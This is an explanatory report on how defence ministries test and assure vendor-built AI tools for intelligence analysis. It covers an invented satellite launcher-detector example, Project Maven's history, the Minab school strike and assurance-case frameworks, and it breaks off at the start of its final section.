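# How defence departments verify vendor-built AI tools for military intelligence

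## What these tools do and what has to be verified

Armed forces collect more satellite images, intercepted messages and published text than their staff can go through, so defence departments buy software to help. An analytic AI system is software that uses artificial intelligence (AI) to find, sort, interpret or summarise information for a human analyst or commander, and does not itself fire a weapon. Private companies build many of these systems. Before anyone relies on one in operations, the department that bought it has to establish that it handles safety and ethical concerns adequately. Engineers call this kind of work assurance, which means producing justified confidence that a system will behave acceptably in its intended use.

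The US Department of Defense counted 378 separate uses of AI in February 2026, according to *Artificial Intelligence*, an October 2026 report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. The figure covers the whole department, not only intelligence work.

That department has had two names since September 2025, when the White House's executive order *Restoring the United States Department of War* (2025) allowed "Department of War" as a secondary title. The old name remains the legal one until Congress changes it. The House of Representatives voted for the change in July 2026, as the Associated Press reported in *House votes for Department of War renaming* (2026), but the two chambers were still negotiating the bill in mid-November, according to Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026). Federal agencies also have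 orders to write "super intelligence" instead of "AI", and in November the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office became the Super Intelligence Office, with its programmes unchanged, as ExecutiveGov reported in *DOW CDAO Rebrands as Super Intelligence Office*.

### What goes in and what comes out

Object detection software takes an image, usually from a satellite or a drone, and returns it with a box around each thing that resembles a category it has learned, such as "tank" or "aircraft", and a score for each box. It learned those categories from large numbers of images that people had labelled, but nobody can collect examples of every situation in advance. If the examples came from a desert in summer, its performance over a snowy forest is unknown. Engineers call such a change between the training data and the real conditions domain shift. *Test and Evaluation Challenges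 in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems* (2023), a National Academies study for the US Air Force, treats it as a basic weakness of these systems.

Search and translation tools take in text or speech, such as intercepted calls, captured documents, news and social media. They produce a translation, a transcript or a ranked list of items that match a query. The ranking matters because an analyst with an hour to spare will open the top thirty results and miss an important message ranked 400th.

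Fusion tools combine several sources into one picture. For example, the software may propose that a radio signal, a vehicle in a drone video and a line in an informant's report all concern the same unit. The Pentagon's Maven began in 2017 by detecting objects in imagery. According to ExecutiveGov's *Cameron Stanley*, it now also merges sensor and intelligence feeds into one interface where users identify targets and weigh responses. Fusion adds a new kind of error, because the software can wrongly match two observations that are each correct.

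Drafting tools rest on large language models, software that has learned from large amounts of text to continue a passage with likely text. The operator supplies documents or data and gets prose back. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, has described using one to write an annual report to Congress in five hours of staff time instead of 200, according to *The Pentagon Turns to AI to Draft Congressional Reports* (2026). Michael said 1.5 million personnel were using the department's generative AI portal in June 2026, up from 80,000 six months earlier. A report to Congress is administrative paperwork, but readers of an intelligence report must be able to trace each statement to a source and know how good that source is.

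Products increasingly chain these functions together. In June 2026 the Pentagon announced Agent Network, in which AI agents will continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and present commanders with options. These agents are models that have memory and tools and choose their own next steps. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) uses Agent Network as its opening case.

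### How a tool that fires nothing can do harm

The most obvious harm is a false identification. For example, a detector might label a crane lorry as a rocket launcher, a hurried analyst might agree, and the lorry's position would go onto a list of targets. A missed threat is harder to notice because nothing appears on the screen, and a commander may see the empty map and assume the area is safe.

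Drafting tools can also invent sources, because a language model can produce a plausible reference to a document that does not exist. For example, a draft might attribute a troop movement to an intercept that never took place. If the report leaves headquarters with that error, a second unit may repeat the claim in its own summary, and a third may then treat the two reports as independent confirmations.

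A search tool can pass an accuracy test and still enable unlawful surveillance, for example by assembling a profile of a citizen whom the armed forces have no right to watch. A US national security directive of June 2026 prohibits the use of AI for unlawful surveillance, as Edwards (2026) reports in *Trump Issues AI National Security Directive*. The UK Ministry of Defence's AI policy, *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible* (2022), includes a lack of privacy for personal data among the harms to prevent, alongside unintended military harm from unpredictable systems.

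All of these errors can reach a strike decision, even though a person makes it. The ministry observes that software which sorts and filters information for decision-makers can blur who is responsible for the result. A commander who picks one of three targets on a screen is choosing only from the targets the software left in. The usual safeguard is an analyst who checks the output, but analysts are known to be prone to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output despite evidence against it. Richard and colleagues therefore treat the operator's reliance on the tool as one of the factors that determine its performance.

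GAO surveyed officials on ten Pentagon AI projects, including tools that identify targets and process surveillance, and six of the ten said their teams had identified risks in operational use, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). The sample is small and includes weapons, so it doesn't show how often teams identify risks in intelligence tools.

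### The principles that departments have adopted

The US Department of Defense adopted five principles for AI in 2020 (*DOD Adopts 5 Principles of Artificial Intelligence Ethics*). People must exercise appropriate judgment and remain answerable (responsible), and the department must take deliberate steps to minimise unintended bias (equitable). The relevant staff must understand the technology and be able to audit its methods and data (traceable). Each capability must have well-defined uses, and testing must cover its safety, security and effectiveness within them (reliable). People must also be able to detect unintended consequences and switch the system off (governable). The UK Ministry of Defence's five principles, from 2022, require it to weigh the effects on everyone concerned, including targets of military action (human-centricity), and to establish clear human accountability and means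 of control (responsibility). The people involved must appropriately understand the system and its outputs (understanding), bias and harm must be mitigated, and systems must be demonstrably reliable, robust and secure (reliability).

Both lists cover back-office software as well as weapons, so they apply to analytic tools. Both also tie reliability to an intended use, so a vendor cannot show that a tool is reliable in general.

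The British and American principles no longer have the same standing. The UK Ministry of Defence reported in 2025 that each British defence organisation has an officer who must show that AI projects have addressed the principles. JSP 936, a policy issued after the principles, builds on them. Defense One (2026) noted that the Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026 leaves out ethical use. Yet in October GAO still described the department's "Responsible AI" programme as its way of carrying out the 2020 principles. A 2021 memo added six tenets on matters such as oversight and monitoring, but Alissa Czyz, who directed the GAO review, stressed to reporters that a memo is not a department instruction. Four of the ten officials in the survey said their project's requirements did not align with the tenets.

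### An invented example

The discussion below uses one invented example. A company sells a defence ministry a tool that marks mobile missile launchers in satellite images and drafts a short report for a headquarters. Each morning the tool takes in new images of a border region, cut into square tiles. It draws boxes around possible launchers, compares them with the previous day's boxes, and writes a paragraph such as "Two probable launchers at the northern depot, not present yesterday."

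Five parties are involved. The vendor, which sells the tool, trained the detector itself, but the language model that writes the paragraph comes from another firm, the model developer. The operator is the serving analyst who looks at the boxes, corrects the draft and sends it on; in other tools the operator may be a targeteer or a staff officer. The tester works for the ministry and collects evidence about how the tool behaves. A senior official decides whether the headquarters may use it.

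A vendor that uses another firm's model can hand over only what it knows about that model. Pentagon contract guidance on language models from October 2026 acknowledges that the information available will depend on the contractor's relationship with the developer, according to The Vanguard USA's *Pentagon issues AI contract templates for unbiased LLM rules*. Part of what the ministry needs should come in a system card, a standard document that describes a system, how its makers built and tested it, and its known limits. For the launcher tool, the ministry would need a card from each firm, or one that honestly covers both components. The UK Ministry of Defence requires named responsibility for each element of a system, including when the components come from several suppliers.

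### Three levels of judgement

A tester can judge the launcher tool's model, the whole system or the human-machine team, and the results may differ.

Suppose a tester runs the detector model on 10,000 tiles for which the ground truth (the correct answer, as far as anyone can know it) is available. Twenty tiles contain one launcher each and the rest contain none. The detector finds 18 of the 20 launchers and wrongly marks 1% of the empty tiles, about 100. It has classified about 9,900 tiles correctly, so the vendor can truthfully advertise 99% accuracy. Yet about 85% of the detector's marks are false, and a tool that never marked anything would score 99.8%.

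The whole system consists of both models, the image feed, the database and the screen. It can produce errors that neither model makes alone. For example, the detector may correctly give very low scores to two boxes around blurred shapes, but the drafting model may receive the boxes without the scores and write "two launchers". The report is then wrong even though each part met its specification.

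The human-machine team is the operator and the tool together, and the headquarters receives the results of their combined work. In the invented trial, an analyst working alone has time to check only half the tiles. An analyst with the tool checks all 118 marks and rejects most of the false ones, but also rejects three real launchers by mistake.

| Invented trial, 20 launchers present | Launchers reported | False reports |
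|---|---|---|
| Tool alone | 18 | 100 |
| Analyst alone | 9 | 1 |
| Analyst with tool | 15 | 10 |

The National Academies consider a human-AI team successful when it does better than the human alone, the AI alone or the previous version of the team. The results in this table are mixed by that standard, because the team finds more launchers than the analyst alone but also raises more false alarms. Whether the tool is worth using depends on the concept of employment, which describes who will use it, for what, under what conditions and with what checks. If the headquarters uses each report to send a drone for a second look, ten false reports lead to ten unnecessary flights, and the tool is well worth having. If the reports feed a target list directly, ten false reports could lead to ten strikes on the wrong vehicles.

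Operators also need calibrated trust, meaning trust that matches how reliable the tool is in the case at hand. The analyst should rely on the detector over terrain like that in its training images and doubt it under fresh snow. A single overall accuracy figure doesn't show how reliability varies with these conditions.

Richard and colleagues divide AI agents into similar nested levels: the model, the agent built around it, and the deployed system with its operators and organisation. They argue that some behaviour appears only in the full system, so it is unclear how much tests of the parts can show about the whole. The launcher tool has no agent, but it has the same problem when the scores are lost between the detector and the draft.

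### Tests, evaluation and the fielding decision

Defence testers distinguish developmental tests from operational tests. A developmental test, such as the trial of the detector on 10,000 tiles, takes place during development and shows whether a system meets its specification. In an operational test, typical users do realistic tasks under realistic conditions. For the launcher tool, a headquarters' own analysts might work night shifts for a week with cloudy images while an exercise team moves real launchers and decoys around a training area. The exercise team knows where every launcher stood, so the tester has ground truth, which may be missing on a real border if nobody ever visits the depot.

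Tests of either kind only produce data. Richard and colleagues separate three activities that people often conflate: testing, evaluation and the determination to field. Testing generates data about a system's behaviour under stated conditions, and evaluation judges the data against stated criteria. In the determination to field, an authority, usually outside the test organisation, weighs that judgement alongside operational need, cost and schedule. In the example, testing produced the table. Evaluation would be the finding that ten false reports exceed the ministry's limit of five. The determination to field is the senior official's decision on whether the headquarters may use the tool in operations.

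An official may also have an accreditation, a formal finding by an authorised body that a model, or the process that produced it, meets a set standard. Accreditation of the vendor's development process would provide little evidence of how well the model works in snow on the border. To connect such findings to the official's decision, testers may write an assurance case, a structured document that sets out claims, evidence and the argument that links them.

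An official can reasonably decide against the evaluators' advice. The National Academies acknowledge that early versions of AI models often perform worse than the systems they are meant to replace, but a ministry with too few analysts and a tense border may accept a flawed tool for drone tasking while forbidding it for targeting. It would be unreasonable, though, to accept the tool without knowing which of these two uses the test results cover.

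## The knowledge gap between developers and intelligence users

The engineers who trained the launcher detector may never have written an intelligence report, and the analyst who checks its detections may never have trained a model. But each makes decisions that depend on what the other knows. For example, the engineers decide what counts as a launcher in the training images, and the analyst decides how much to trust a score of 0.8. The ministry's tester, who should catch the resulting mistakes, may lack both kinds of knowledge.

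### What developers may not know

Imagery analysts usually call an object possible, probable or confirmed, and their organisation sets rules for each word. "Confirmed" may require a clear view of particular features or an independent second source. Suppose the vendor hires people without this training to label 50,000 images. They mark every long lorry with a tube on its back as a launcher, including hundreds that an analyst would call only possible, and a few water tankers. The detector learns to label images the same way. If the vendor then tests it on images that the same people labelled, it will score well because the test labels contain the same mistakes.

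Analysts also grade their sources. NATO forces commonly give a report a letter from A to F for the reliability of the source and a number from 1 to 6 for the credibility of the information. A developer unfamiliar with these grades may remove them as clutter when preparing text for a language model. The model then summarises a trusted agent's first-hand sighting and an anonymous social media post in the same tone. The output has no provenance (a record of where each statement came from), so headquarters staff can't tell which statements are less reliable.

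Someone at the vendor has to choose the score above which the detector draws a box, and the right choice depends on how bad each kind of error is. If p is the probability that an image tile contains a launcher, a box is worthwhile when p × (harm of a miss) is greater than (1 − p) × (harm of a false report). The threshold is therefore the harm of a false report divided by the sum of the two harms. If missing a launcher is 50 times as bad as wasting a drone flight on a false report, the tool should box anything above about 2%. If the boxes feed a target list, and striking the wrong vehicle is ten times as bad as missing a launcher, the threshold rises to about 91%. A contract that requires only "95% accuracy" doesn't specify how bad either error is, so the engineers will probably weigh the two equally and set the threshold at 50%, which is wrong for both uses.

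Test images often look better than field images, which may be compressed, several days old and half covered by cloud. The share of a detector's marks that are correct also depends on how common the targets are. In the invented trial, where launchers were rare, most of the detector's marks were false. On a vendor's test set in which half the tiles contain launchers, about 99% of the same detector's marks would be correct.

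### What analysts may not know

A vendor might describe its training set as "200,000 satellite images from 14 countries", but an analyst needs to know whether any of them show launchers in snow, under netting or from a low angle. When images differ from the training data, detectors usually keep drawing boxes and attaching scores without any warning. *Point, click, destroy*, a review of the 2026 book *Project Maven* by the Bloomberg reporter Katrina Manson, reports that the success rate of the Pentagon's Maven models fell from 70% in Afghanistan to 30% in the Philippines, where people appeared against thick green jungle instead of dusty yellow ground.

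The detector's confidence scores are easy to misread. A score of 0.9 beside a box means a 90% chance of a launcher only if someone has compared the scores with outcomes and found that about 90% of the boxes scored 0.9 were launchers. Engineers call such scores calibrated, and a detector that is calibrated over desert can be poorly calibrated over snow. Intelligence staff have another reason to misread the scores, because "high confidence" in their own reports describes the quality and quantity of the sources.

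Analysts who can't tell why a tool makes mistakes tend to work around it. They may filter out every box scored below 0.95 to shorten the queue, which will remove partly hidden launchers first. They may approve boxes in bulk, or abandon the approved tool and paste a report into a commercial chatbot that the ministry has never examined. Switching the tool off is safer than any of these, but the developer learns nothing from it unless someone asks why the analysts stopped using the tool.

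### Builders and testers in separate organisations

Companies build these systems and government bodies test them, and information gets lost between the two. Seif, Sonanis and colleagues argue in *Towards Multi-Fidelity Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning-Based Systems* (2024) that this separation makes many testing methods from AI research inadequate for Pentagon purchases. The department may have no right to see the company's training and test data, and may be unable to share its own sensitive mission data with the company.

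In the launcher example, the vendor can't try the detector on the ministry's secret images of the border, and the ministry's tester can't check whether the test images also appear in the vendor's training set. If some do, the detector will score better on them than it would on new images, and the tester won't be able to tell.

Seif and colleagues add that testers struggle to combine the results of contractor, developmental and operational tests, because these tests have different aims, happen in different organisations and reproduce real conditions to different degrees. Live trials, the traditional source of data, give too few examples to show how an AI model behaves across all its operating conditions. The researchers want testing to include realistic conditions earlier and to continue after fielding, with everyone's results combined into one body of evidence.

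The Pentagon's January 2026 strategy requires the department to adopt leading AI models within 30 days of their release, which leaves little time for any of this. In their commentary *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, Kane and Chaudhry (2026) argue that evaluation staff and facilities haven't kept pace. They write that the department went from one AI vendor to eight on its most highly classified networks in May without a matching increase in its capacity to evaluate them.

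### Maven's first years

Project Maven is the best-documented case of a department trying to close these gaps, and it began badly. A colleague of Marine colonel and intelligence officer Drew Cukor paid a start-up $120,000 to train a model on unclassified drone footage. The demonstration, which put a white dot on the screen whenever a certain object appeared, helped persuade Robert Work, then deputy secretary of defense, to approve the project in April 2017. Cukor ran it until late 2021. *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026), a review of Manson's book, recounts this history.

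Robert Work wanted algorithms in the field by the end of the year. Manson told Hendrix (2026) in the interview *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare* that the team sent them to Somalia partly because a failure there would upset few people. The software assessed each frame of video separately, so its labels flickered on and off. It also marked nearly everything, and the analysts soon stopped using it.

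The team then sent someone who understood watching drone video to sit among the analysts. That person got them to try again and to adjust how the tool displayed its detections. One question was whether to mark a person with an outlined box or a solid blob, which could hide a weapon on the person's shoulder. A developer who had only seen accuracy scores would have had little reason to ask. Eventually, during a live raid, an algorithm marked someone hiding in bushes whom none of the human screeners had seen. Even so, Kraus writes, more than half of Maven's detections were wrong.

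Google supplied some of the algorithms, and Cukor hoped it would also build a map display for the whole system. Democracy Now! reported that more than 3,000 Google workers signed a letter opposing the work. In 2018 Google decided not to renew its contract, which ended in 2019, but its algorithms stayed in use in Afghanistan. Another company maintained them until early 2020, when Apple bought that company and stopped the Maven work. A department can therefore end up with a model that has no developer available to answer questions about it.

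Cukor asked Palantir, a data-analysis company whose software he had helped introduce in Afghanistan in 2011, to build the display instead. After a pilot of about six months, in which Palantir competed with other firms, its prototype became Maven Smart System, the single interface that Maven's users work in today.

### Four years beside the 18th Airborne Corps

The US Army's 18th Airborne Corps, which deploys at short notice, began testing the platform for targeting in 2020. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024), a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, describes how the corps tested it. Probasco's team interviewed soldiers, officials and contractors between June 2023 and February 2024, and watched one of the development exercises.

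The corps built its work around a series of exercises called Scarlet Dragon. Soldiers looked for possible targets, identified them, discarded the unlawful ones, ranked the rest and assigned them to firing units. They began with simulations and progressed to firing live rounds at practice targets. Development ran in 90-day cycles timed to fit regular exercises, so developers saw within weeks when a feature didn't work in the field. Colonel Joe O'Callaghan, who led the work for the corps, could set goals for each cycle instead of fixing requirements years ahead. At least 21 companies took part, and the programme sometimes gave several of them the same task.

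Company engineers sat beside the soldiers during exercises, taught them the system and collected complaints. Palantir's engineers also went on several deployments abroad. When soldiers noticed that an algorithm was getting worse as the weather changed, they could consult the developers and get an improved version quickly. Operators also switched algorithms off when they saw accuracy fall, and Probasco suggests their scepticism was justified. But these were experienced users, and an analyst in the first week with a tool has no earlier performance to compare it with.

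Probasco's best-known finding is that the corps, with roughly 20 people, matched the performance of the 2003 Iraq war's targeting cell, which had more than 2,000 and is widely regarded as the most efficient in American history. No published measurements support the comparison. Probasco left out details of the system because the military was still using it, and the study doesn't give the number of targets, the time per decision or the error rate for either cell. It also compares a cell in exercises with a cell in a war, and it is unclear whether the 20 include the company engineers. The finding is good evidence that the software removed a great deal of clerical work, but weak evidence about how often the smaller cell was right.

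The corps took the system to Europe when Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022. The AI was not ready for snow, Ukraine or tanks, Manson recounts in Bateman and Manson (2026), *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine*. The team gathered new images, including some of the long column of Russian tanks heading for Kyiv, and asked companies to retrain the algorithms overnight. Retraining that fast fills a gap in training data quickly but leaves testers almost no time to check the new model. Detections improved enough for the corps to pass 267 "points of interest" to Ukraine on its busiest day, according to Kraus. Manson's book also quotes an officer who said "Accept. Accept. Accept." to describe agreeing with the algorithm in quick succession.

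### Published accuracy figures

Maven correctly identified objects about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts, and its rate fell below 30% in bad weather or poor visibility. Air Force Times attributes these figures to Pentagon data that Bloomberg published in 2024. They are the most informative public figures, but they lack details an outsider would need to use them, such as which objects and sensors the testers chose and how they counted false detections. As the launcher example shows, the same percentage can result from very different mixtures of errors.

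The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which took over Maven's imagery work in January 2023, has a more favourable view. It reports in *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence* that it has improved its models "to meet or exceed" human performance in detecting, classifying and tracking objects, but gives no test data there. Both statements could be true, because the models have changed since the earlier tests and NGA may have meant favourable conditions. However, the 60% figure comes with a human comparison and a bad-weather result, so it deserves more weight until NGA publishes something comparable. That may not happen soon, because Maven has been exempt from freedom-of-information requests for years and its budget is secret.

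### The campaign against Iran

The United States began a campaign of air and missile strikes on Iran on 28 February 2026. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reported that senior officials said they relied on Maven Smart System to identify the most important targets and help choose weapons. The system helped the military strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, according to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, put the total at 13,000 targets in 38 days.

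Stanley gave that figure at a conference on 22 September. *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) reports that James Mazol, a deputy under secretary of defense, said at the same event that Maven had grown from about 50,000 users in January to more than 100,000. Palantir has claimed that the number of users doubles every six months. All these numbers come from people with a stake in the system, and they measure activity rather than whether the targets struck were the right ones.

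CSIS argues that the system can speed up targeting decisions without making them less rigorous, because analysts no longer have to gather data from separate systems. Manson is more worried, and says the system could process around 1,000 targets a day before it included large language models and 5,000 afterwards, while the ability to cross-check them is eroding (GZERO Media, 2026). The language model was Anthropic's Claude until 2026, when the Pentagon ordered its contractors to remove it after a dispute over limits on its use. Commanders decide whether to use the saved time for checking or for more targets.

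### The school at Minab

On the first day of the campaign, two American Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh Elementary School in Minab, southern Iran, killing more than 150 people, including at least 123 children. Bloomberg later investigated the strike, drawing on more than two dozen current and former officials, and The Free Press Journal's *Minab School Strike* summarises what they said about the Pentagon's internal inquiry.

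The school stood on land that once belonged to a military compound. By about 2017, walls and separate entrances divided the two, and satellite images from the following year showed a football field and brightly painted structures. An analyst recorded changes at the site in 2019, but in a system that was not connected to the main targeting database, which continued to list the site as an Iranian Revolutionary Guard facility. Targeting officials relied on satellite images about seven years old, according to a New York Times report that Bloomberg cites.

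Officials told Bloomberg that some staff at US Central Command, which ran the campaign, had too much confidence in Maven and expected it to detect outdated or contradictory intelligence. They also blamed a faster targeting process and cuts to the staff who work on protecting civilians. Palantir told Bloomberg that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies", and that there was no evidence that its software was responsible for the strike. People familiar with its contracts agreed that the government is responsible for the quality of the data, but added that users can come to expect more of a tool than its formal role covers.

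The public evidence doesn't show that an AI system selected the school in Minab, Iran, by itself, according to The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike*. In March, sources blamed people and old information in Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*. Heise online's *Alleged US attack on school in Iran* reports that Claude apparently played no decisive part in choosing the target. A United Nations fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States was directly responsible and that the strike was a war crime. The United States has denied this, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery*.

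All of this comes from officials' accounts of an unpublished inquiry. In mid-October the Pentagon said the investigation was ongoing, though officials said it had been nearly complete for months. Advisers to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth planned to hold the report back until after the November elections at the earliest, according to a Bloomberg story that The Straits Times ran as *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*.

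If the officials' account is right, a higher detection score would not have saved the school. The staff believed that the tool checked the age and consistency of its data, its maker says it was never meant to, and apparently nobody had made this clear to the people choosing targets. A buyer can clarify this with little effort. The concept of employment can list which checks the tool performs and which are left to the staff, and a tester can plant an out-of-date record in an exercise to see whether anyone catches it.

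### The Marines' trial of a generative tool

A smaller trial with less at stake shows the same division of work. About 2,500 US service members of the 15th Marine Expeditionary Unit spent much of 2024 aboard three ships in the Pacific. Those who sorted foreign intelligence used generative AI to do it for the first time, according to an April 2025 MIT Technology Review article excerpted as OODA Loop's *Generative AI is learning to spy for the US military*. Two officers said they used it to search thousands of unclassified articles, reports, images and videos from the countries they visited, much faster than before.

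The tool came from Vannevar Labs, a start-up founded by former CIA staff, which has a Pentagon contract worth $99 million. It draws on open sources in 80 languages from more than 180 countries, according to Inside Telecom. Vannevar Labs (2025) reports on its own website that Captain Kristin Enzenauer used the tool to collect mentions of the unit in foreign media and produce a summary for commanders about every two weeks. Captain Will Lowdon used it to help draft daily intelligence reports, and said that "we still need to validate the sources".

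Lowdon's remark is reassuring because it shows at least one user knew which job the tool didn't do. The other evidence is officers' testimony that the tool saved time. To judge the quality of the summaries, a tester would need to sample them, have linguists read the original articles, and count the mentions the tool missed, mistranslated or attributed to the wrong outlet. Commanders who see one summary a fortnight can't do this themselves.

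The founders' background may have helped, because people who have worked in an intelligence agency know that an analyst will want to open the original article and can build in the link from the start. But a Marine captain still needs training, or someone to ask, to learn how the language model fails.

### Engineers in units, veterans on staff, technologists in uniform

Posting engineers to units has the best evidence. In Somalia, one person who knew the analysts' work revived a tool they had abandoned, and in the 18th Airborne Corps, engineers shortened the time between a complaint and a repair. Both accounts come largely from people who took part, and neither compares the results with those of a similar unit without engineers. Still, it is easy to see how the practice helps, because an engineer who watches an analyst ignore a flickering box learns something that was not in any requirements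 document.

Having engineers on hand also has drawbacks. They may fix problems without writing them down, so the next unit meets the same problems and the tester never hears of them. Probasco notes that the Pentagon's inspector general praised the Maven team's contract management in 2022 and criticised it only for not documenting its processes thoroughly enough. A unit with this support also performs better than units that will get the software without it. If the launcher tool does well in a trial where the vendor's staff adjusted the threshold each morning, the result applies only to headquarters that will have the same help. Maven has more than 100,000 users, too many for all of them to get that help.

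Hiring veterans is a cheaper option for a vendor and can prevent crude mistakes in labels and requirements. But veterans' knowledge is limited to the jobs they did and becomes more dated each year. Manson told Hendrix that Palantir often hired from the middle ranks and sought support among front-line users rather than the most senior officers. These hires understand the work but are also effective salespeople, so a department should not treat a former officer's endorsement as test evidence.

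Probasco puts most hope in officers who understand operations, technology and contracting, and recommends training and career paths that would produce more of them. These officers answer to the department instead of the vendor. But there are few of them, and Maven depended heavily on Cukor and O'Callaghan. Such officers also aren't necessarily neutral about projects they have championed. Cukor spent hours at Palantir on Friday evenings during the pilot, and some people accused him of favouring the company. He denied it, no accusation was ever upheld as far as Manson could learn, and he never went to work for Palantir.

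Critics who argue that closeness to users and vendors weakens independence usually cite that episode. They can be right even if there was no misconduct. Some companies on Maven worked at a loss or before they had a contract, which gave them a strong interest in visible success. General Michael Kurilla, then the corps commander, judged progress by targeting efficiency, which can improve while false identifications rise. Even MORSE Corporation, which did the continuous testing, was a contractor hired to support the same development cycle.

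Keeping testers away from the vendor also causes problems, as Seif and colleagues show, because testers who arrive at the end without the vendor's data can't tell what they are testing. It makes sense for testers to work closely with the engineers during development but judge the tool without them. In the launcher example, the ministry's testers would attend the exercises from the beginning and read the engineers' log of every change. They would also hold back a set of border images that the vendor never sees, have the ministry's own analysts label them, and run the final trial without the vendor's staff in the room. NGA has taken similar steps, with a pilot scheme for accrediting imagery models and a course that teaches developers and users to assess the risks of AI in their work.

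## Turning safety and ethics principles into testable claims

Even with good access to the vendor and a private set of border images, a tester needs to know what result would count as a pass, and the official principles don't settle that. The Department of Defense's "equitable" principle calls only for "deliberate steps" against bias, so a project could comply by taking steps that achieved nothing. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (JSP 936, 2024) defines reliability as behaviour that "meets the intended outcomes within acceptable performance criteria", but someone still has to set those criteria. For the launcher tool, they would have to cover the types of launcher, the terrain, the weather and the number of mistakes allowed.

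The ministry distinguishes reliability from robustness, which it defines as the ability to handle inputs outside the intended design. A detector that finds 95% of launchers over desert may be reliable there but not robust if it marks farm machinery as launchers after snowfall. The ministry also declines to list acceptable systems because it holds that compliance depends on how a system does its job.

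Better vocabulary helps only a little. *A Common Language for Responsible AI*, from Georgetown's CSET, proposed replacing several of the Pentagon's words with terms from the US standards institute NIST, such as "safe" for "governable". The presidential directive of June 2026 has its own list, "reliable, robust, steerable and controllable", according to Edwards. Shared terms let two offices discuss the same property, but testers still need a defined limit for "safe", as they did for "governable".

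### From a principle to a pass mark

Safety engineers start with the harm a system could cause. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (Kapusta, Jin and colleagues, 2025) defines a harm as an undesirable impact on people, property, the environment, society or the mission, and a hazard as a condition that can lead to one. Kapusta and colleagues, several of whom work in the Pentagon's AI office, note that much of the existing safety literature isn't designed for risks that cause no direct physical harm. Most of the risks of a tool that only writes reports are of this kind.

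To test whether the launcher tool is "reliable", evaluators can start with a specific hazard. One hazard is that the tool misses launchers in snow and the headquarters assumes the area is safe. The tool must therefore be able to find launchers in snow. The measure is the share of real launchers it finds in snowy images, and the threshold might be 80%. The evidence is a test on snowy images that the vendor has never seen, with enough launchers to support the figure.

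Proving that a tool meets a requirement can take a lot of test data. If a hypothetical detector found 18 of 20 launchers, or 90%, its true rate could still be as low as about 72% (the lower limit at 95% confidence), so the result wouldn't prove that it meets an 80% requirement. Showing a rate of at least 90% with the same confidence would take a test with at least 29 launchers, and the detector would have to find all 29. Under JSP 936, project teams must show that performance targets are met with a level of confidence that matches the risk of failure.

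To test whether a tool is "equitable", the tester must first decide whom it might treat unequally. Suppose 2,000 of the empty tiles show farming villages, where water tankers are common, and 70 of the detector's 100 false marks fall there. The false-mark rate is then 3.5% in the villages and about 0.4% elsewhere, although the average is 1%. The ministry might require that no district exceed twice the average. Engineers could meet that limit by raising the score threshold over villages, but the tool would then miss more launchers parked there. Somebody has to choose which error to even out, because the principle doesn't specify one.

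A threshold often comes from the performance of whatever the tool replaces. Under *Principles into Practice*, a guidance card for British project teams, an AI system must be at least as reliable as the people or system it replaces. JSP 936 has a similar test called "Globally At Least Equivalent". That test is hard to apply to the invented trial, where the tool led to more launchers being found but also to more false reports. A global comparison also lets better performance over desert make up for worse performance over villages.

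Ready-made measures can't replace this reasoning. The European Defence Agency's *Trustworthiness for AI in Defence* defines properties and proposes metrics for them. For explainability, it suggests measuring how relevant a piece of information is to a set of standard questions. A drafting model could score well on that measure and still omit the date of the image, which an analyst may need most.

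Machine learning also makes it harder to trace a requirement to the code that meets it, because the system's behaviour comes from data. The UK Ministry of Defence therefore requires a team to show that the training algorithm and the data requirements together meet the intent. If a tool must recognise launchers in snow, the team would specify how many snowy examples the training set needs and then check that the vendor's set includes them.

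### The assurance case and its three phases

A tool can pass many tests that have little to do with how a headquarters will use it. An assurance case is meant to prevent this by explaining why the evidence supports each claim. In Kapusta and colleagues' framework, the top claim is that, within its defined scope and throughout its life, "the system will achieve its intended outcomes without introducing unacceptable risks". Developers break this into smaller claims until each is specific enough to check.

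In the first phase, preparing for assurance, the developers describe the need, the system, its users and any misuse they can foresee. They define the claims, the evidence each one needs, and how reviewers will accept or reject that evidence. They also plan how to monitor the system once it is in use. They do all this before they have the main results, which makes it harder to adjust a claim to fit them.

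In the second phase, called "establish assurance", the developers plan and carry out an assessment, which can be a test, audit, survey or inspection. They analyse the results, make improvements and check that the improvements worked. They repeat this cycle, adding evidence until the people responsible have reviewed and accepted the case.

The third phase is maintaining assurance. Staff monitor the system, collect operators' complaints, control new versions and retraining, investigate incidents, and reassess the system at intervals and after major changes. Three of the ten officials in the GAO survey didn't know whether anyone would continuously monitor their projects after deployment, according to KJZZ. The argument is weaker for AI agents because nobody can list in advance all the steps they may choose.

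The framework also brings together reviews that usually happen in separate offices. Otherwise, a security team might check the launcher-detection tool's network while imagery testers check its detections, without either team asking whether a patterned tarpaulin could hide a launcher from the software.

Kapusta and colleagues don't set acceptable levels of performance or risk, prescribe test methods or assign roles. They leave system developers to set the criteria that others use to express their confidence, and acknowledge that practical use will need more detail. A ministry that adopts the framework should therefore write the criteria itself, or the vendor will in effect choose how its own tool is judged.

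### A case for the launcher tool

The ministry's top claim might be that when trained analysts at the border headquarters use the tool to decide where to send drones, they find more launchers than they would without it, at an acceptable risk to people in the region. The claim does not cover target lists. The whole example is invented, including the sub-claims and their thresholds.

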